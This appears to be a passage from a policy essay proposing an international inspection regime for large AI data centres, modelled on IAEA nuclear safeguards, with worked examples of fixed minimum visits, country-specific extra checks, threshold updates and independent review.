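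Part of China's complaint is sound, although China is defending its own companies, as Russia was defending its own interests when it criticised the IAEA. Malaysia and Thailand had no vote on rules that affect their data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips for harmless work also faces the same restriction as one that works for the army, unless it falls under a narrow exemption.

The Southeast Asian governments named in the November rule have been much milder. Singapore said it took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule, and Malaysia was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips from its territory. In these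 statements, all reported by Ang, none of the four governments called the rule discriminatory. In 2025, by contrast, Poland had called its place in the middle group unjustified.

The Southeast Asian governments may have been more restrained because they had a specific charge to answer. They could investigate smuggling, while Poland had nothing comparable to correct. But Southeast Asian data centres also depend on American chips, and a government may keep quiet about unfair treatment when it needs the other side's goodwill. Their restraint is therefore some evidence that giving reasons helps, but it doesn't show that they accept the list.

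Developing countries may also object to having no say in how the checks work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could leave the Global South with verification systems that it "can use but cannot govern". Meeting this objection would require giving these countries votes on the body that adopts the factors and hiring some of their nationals as inspectors, as well as publishing the factors.

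### A design that combines the two

The two methods can be combined. Every data centre above a common threshold would receive the same minimum checks, and facts about the country could justify extra checks but not fewer. No government has adopted this design, and the case for it is an inference from the nuclear record.

Suppose the licensing threshold is 10,000 advanced chips at one site or several linked ones, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. Each facility above it registers its chips, logs its computing, passes a yearly security assessment and receives four random visits a year. Country factors can add as many as four visits a year and checks outside the facility. They cannot reduce the minimum, limit the number of chips or cause the inspectorate to refuse a licence. A company loses its licence only for breaking a rule that applies to every facility.

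Countries A and B each have a licensed data centre with 20,000 chips. Import records match the declarations in country A, but in country B nobody can find 5,000 imported chips. Both data centres receive the four basic visits, and inspectors in country B also examine customs files and large electricity connections. They should do most of the extra work away from the licensed site, because further visits to it would not reveal chips kept elsewhere. The ceiling on visits also limits the harm from bias, since hostile staff could at most double the visits to B's data centre.

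The fixed minimum costs money. An inspectorate covering 50 facilities makes 200 basic visits a year, four to each. If 30 of those facilities are in countries with excellent records, where a fully tailored system might make only one visit each, the minimum requires 90 extra visits. That is a large expense, but it protects against a wrong judgement about a trusted country and gives every government a number to compare.

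| Safeguard | Nuclear experience that supports it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | The uniform Safeguards Criteria protected against mistakes about a country's capability | Visits to low-risk sites |
| Country factors only add checks | Cooley and Moran would let poor cooperation increase the work but not the detection target | Good conduct earns little relief |
| Political mandate before use | Russia still disputes a method on which the Board never voted | Delay, and a chance for governments to block it |
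| Published procedures | Relations improved in 2014 after the IAEA answered questions in detail | Cheats learn something about the system |
| Reasons given to the state | The Additional Protocol requires written reasons for some visits | Warning, and possible exposure of sources |
| Independent review | No outsider has been able to confirm that the IAEA treats states evenly | Staff, and access to companies' secrets |

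The mandate would be the hardest of these to reconcile with the speed of AI. The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol about three and a half years after the Secretariat began its review. An AI threshold that took as long to approve could be badly out of date by the time it was adopted. Governments could instead vote once on the minimum checks, the list of factors and a formula for the threshold, and let technical staff use the formula to update the threshold. If the same training came to need only a third as much computing power, the threshold would fall from 10,000 chips to about 3,300 without another vote. Staff would still have to estimate how much the computing requirement had fallen, so they should publish the estimate and the evidence for it.

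Giving reasons for extra checks is also riskier in AI, because a company can delete a training log in minutes, while a government that learns of the IAEA's suspicions cannot clear out a hidden centrifuge hall overnight. Before explaining what they were looking for, inspectors would therefore need copies of the logs in storage that the company cannot alter, similar to the mailbox declarations at some nuclear plants. They could then tell the government which factor had led to the extra checks and what would end them, even if they had to protect the source of a tip.

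Reviewers should see the country files and the inspection records, and some of them should come from governments outside the leading group. They could compare similar data centres in different countries, as an outside team could do for reactors. This would be easier in some ways than comparing reactors, because chips of the same model are nearly identical, but more commercially sensitive, because reviewers could tell from the logs what each company was working on.

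These safeguards would help little if the leading AI states stayed outside the minimum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an international AI agency could expand its safeguards gradually, and points out that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency should instead start with the largest data centres, many of which are in the United States and China. Smaller countries would then see the most powerful members accept inspections first.
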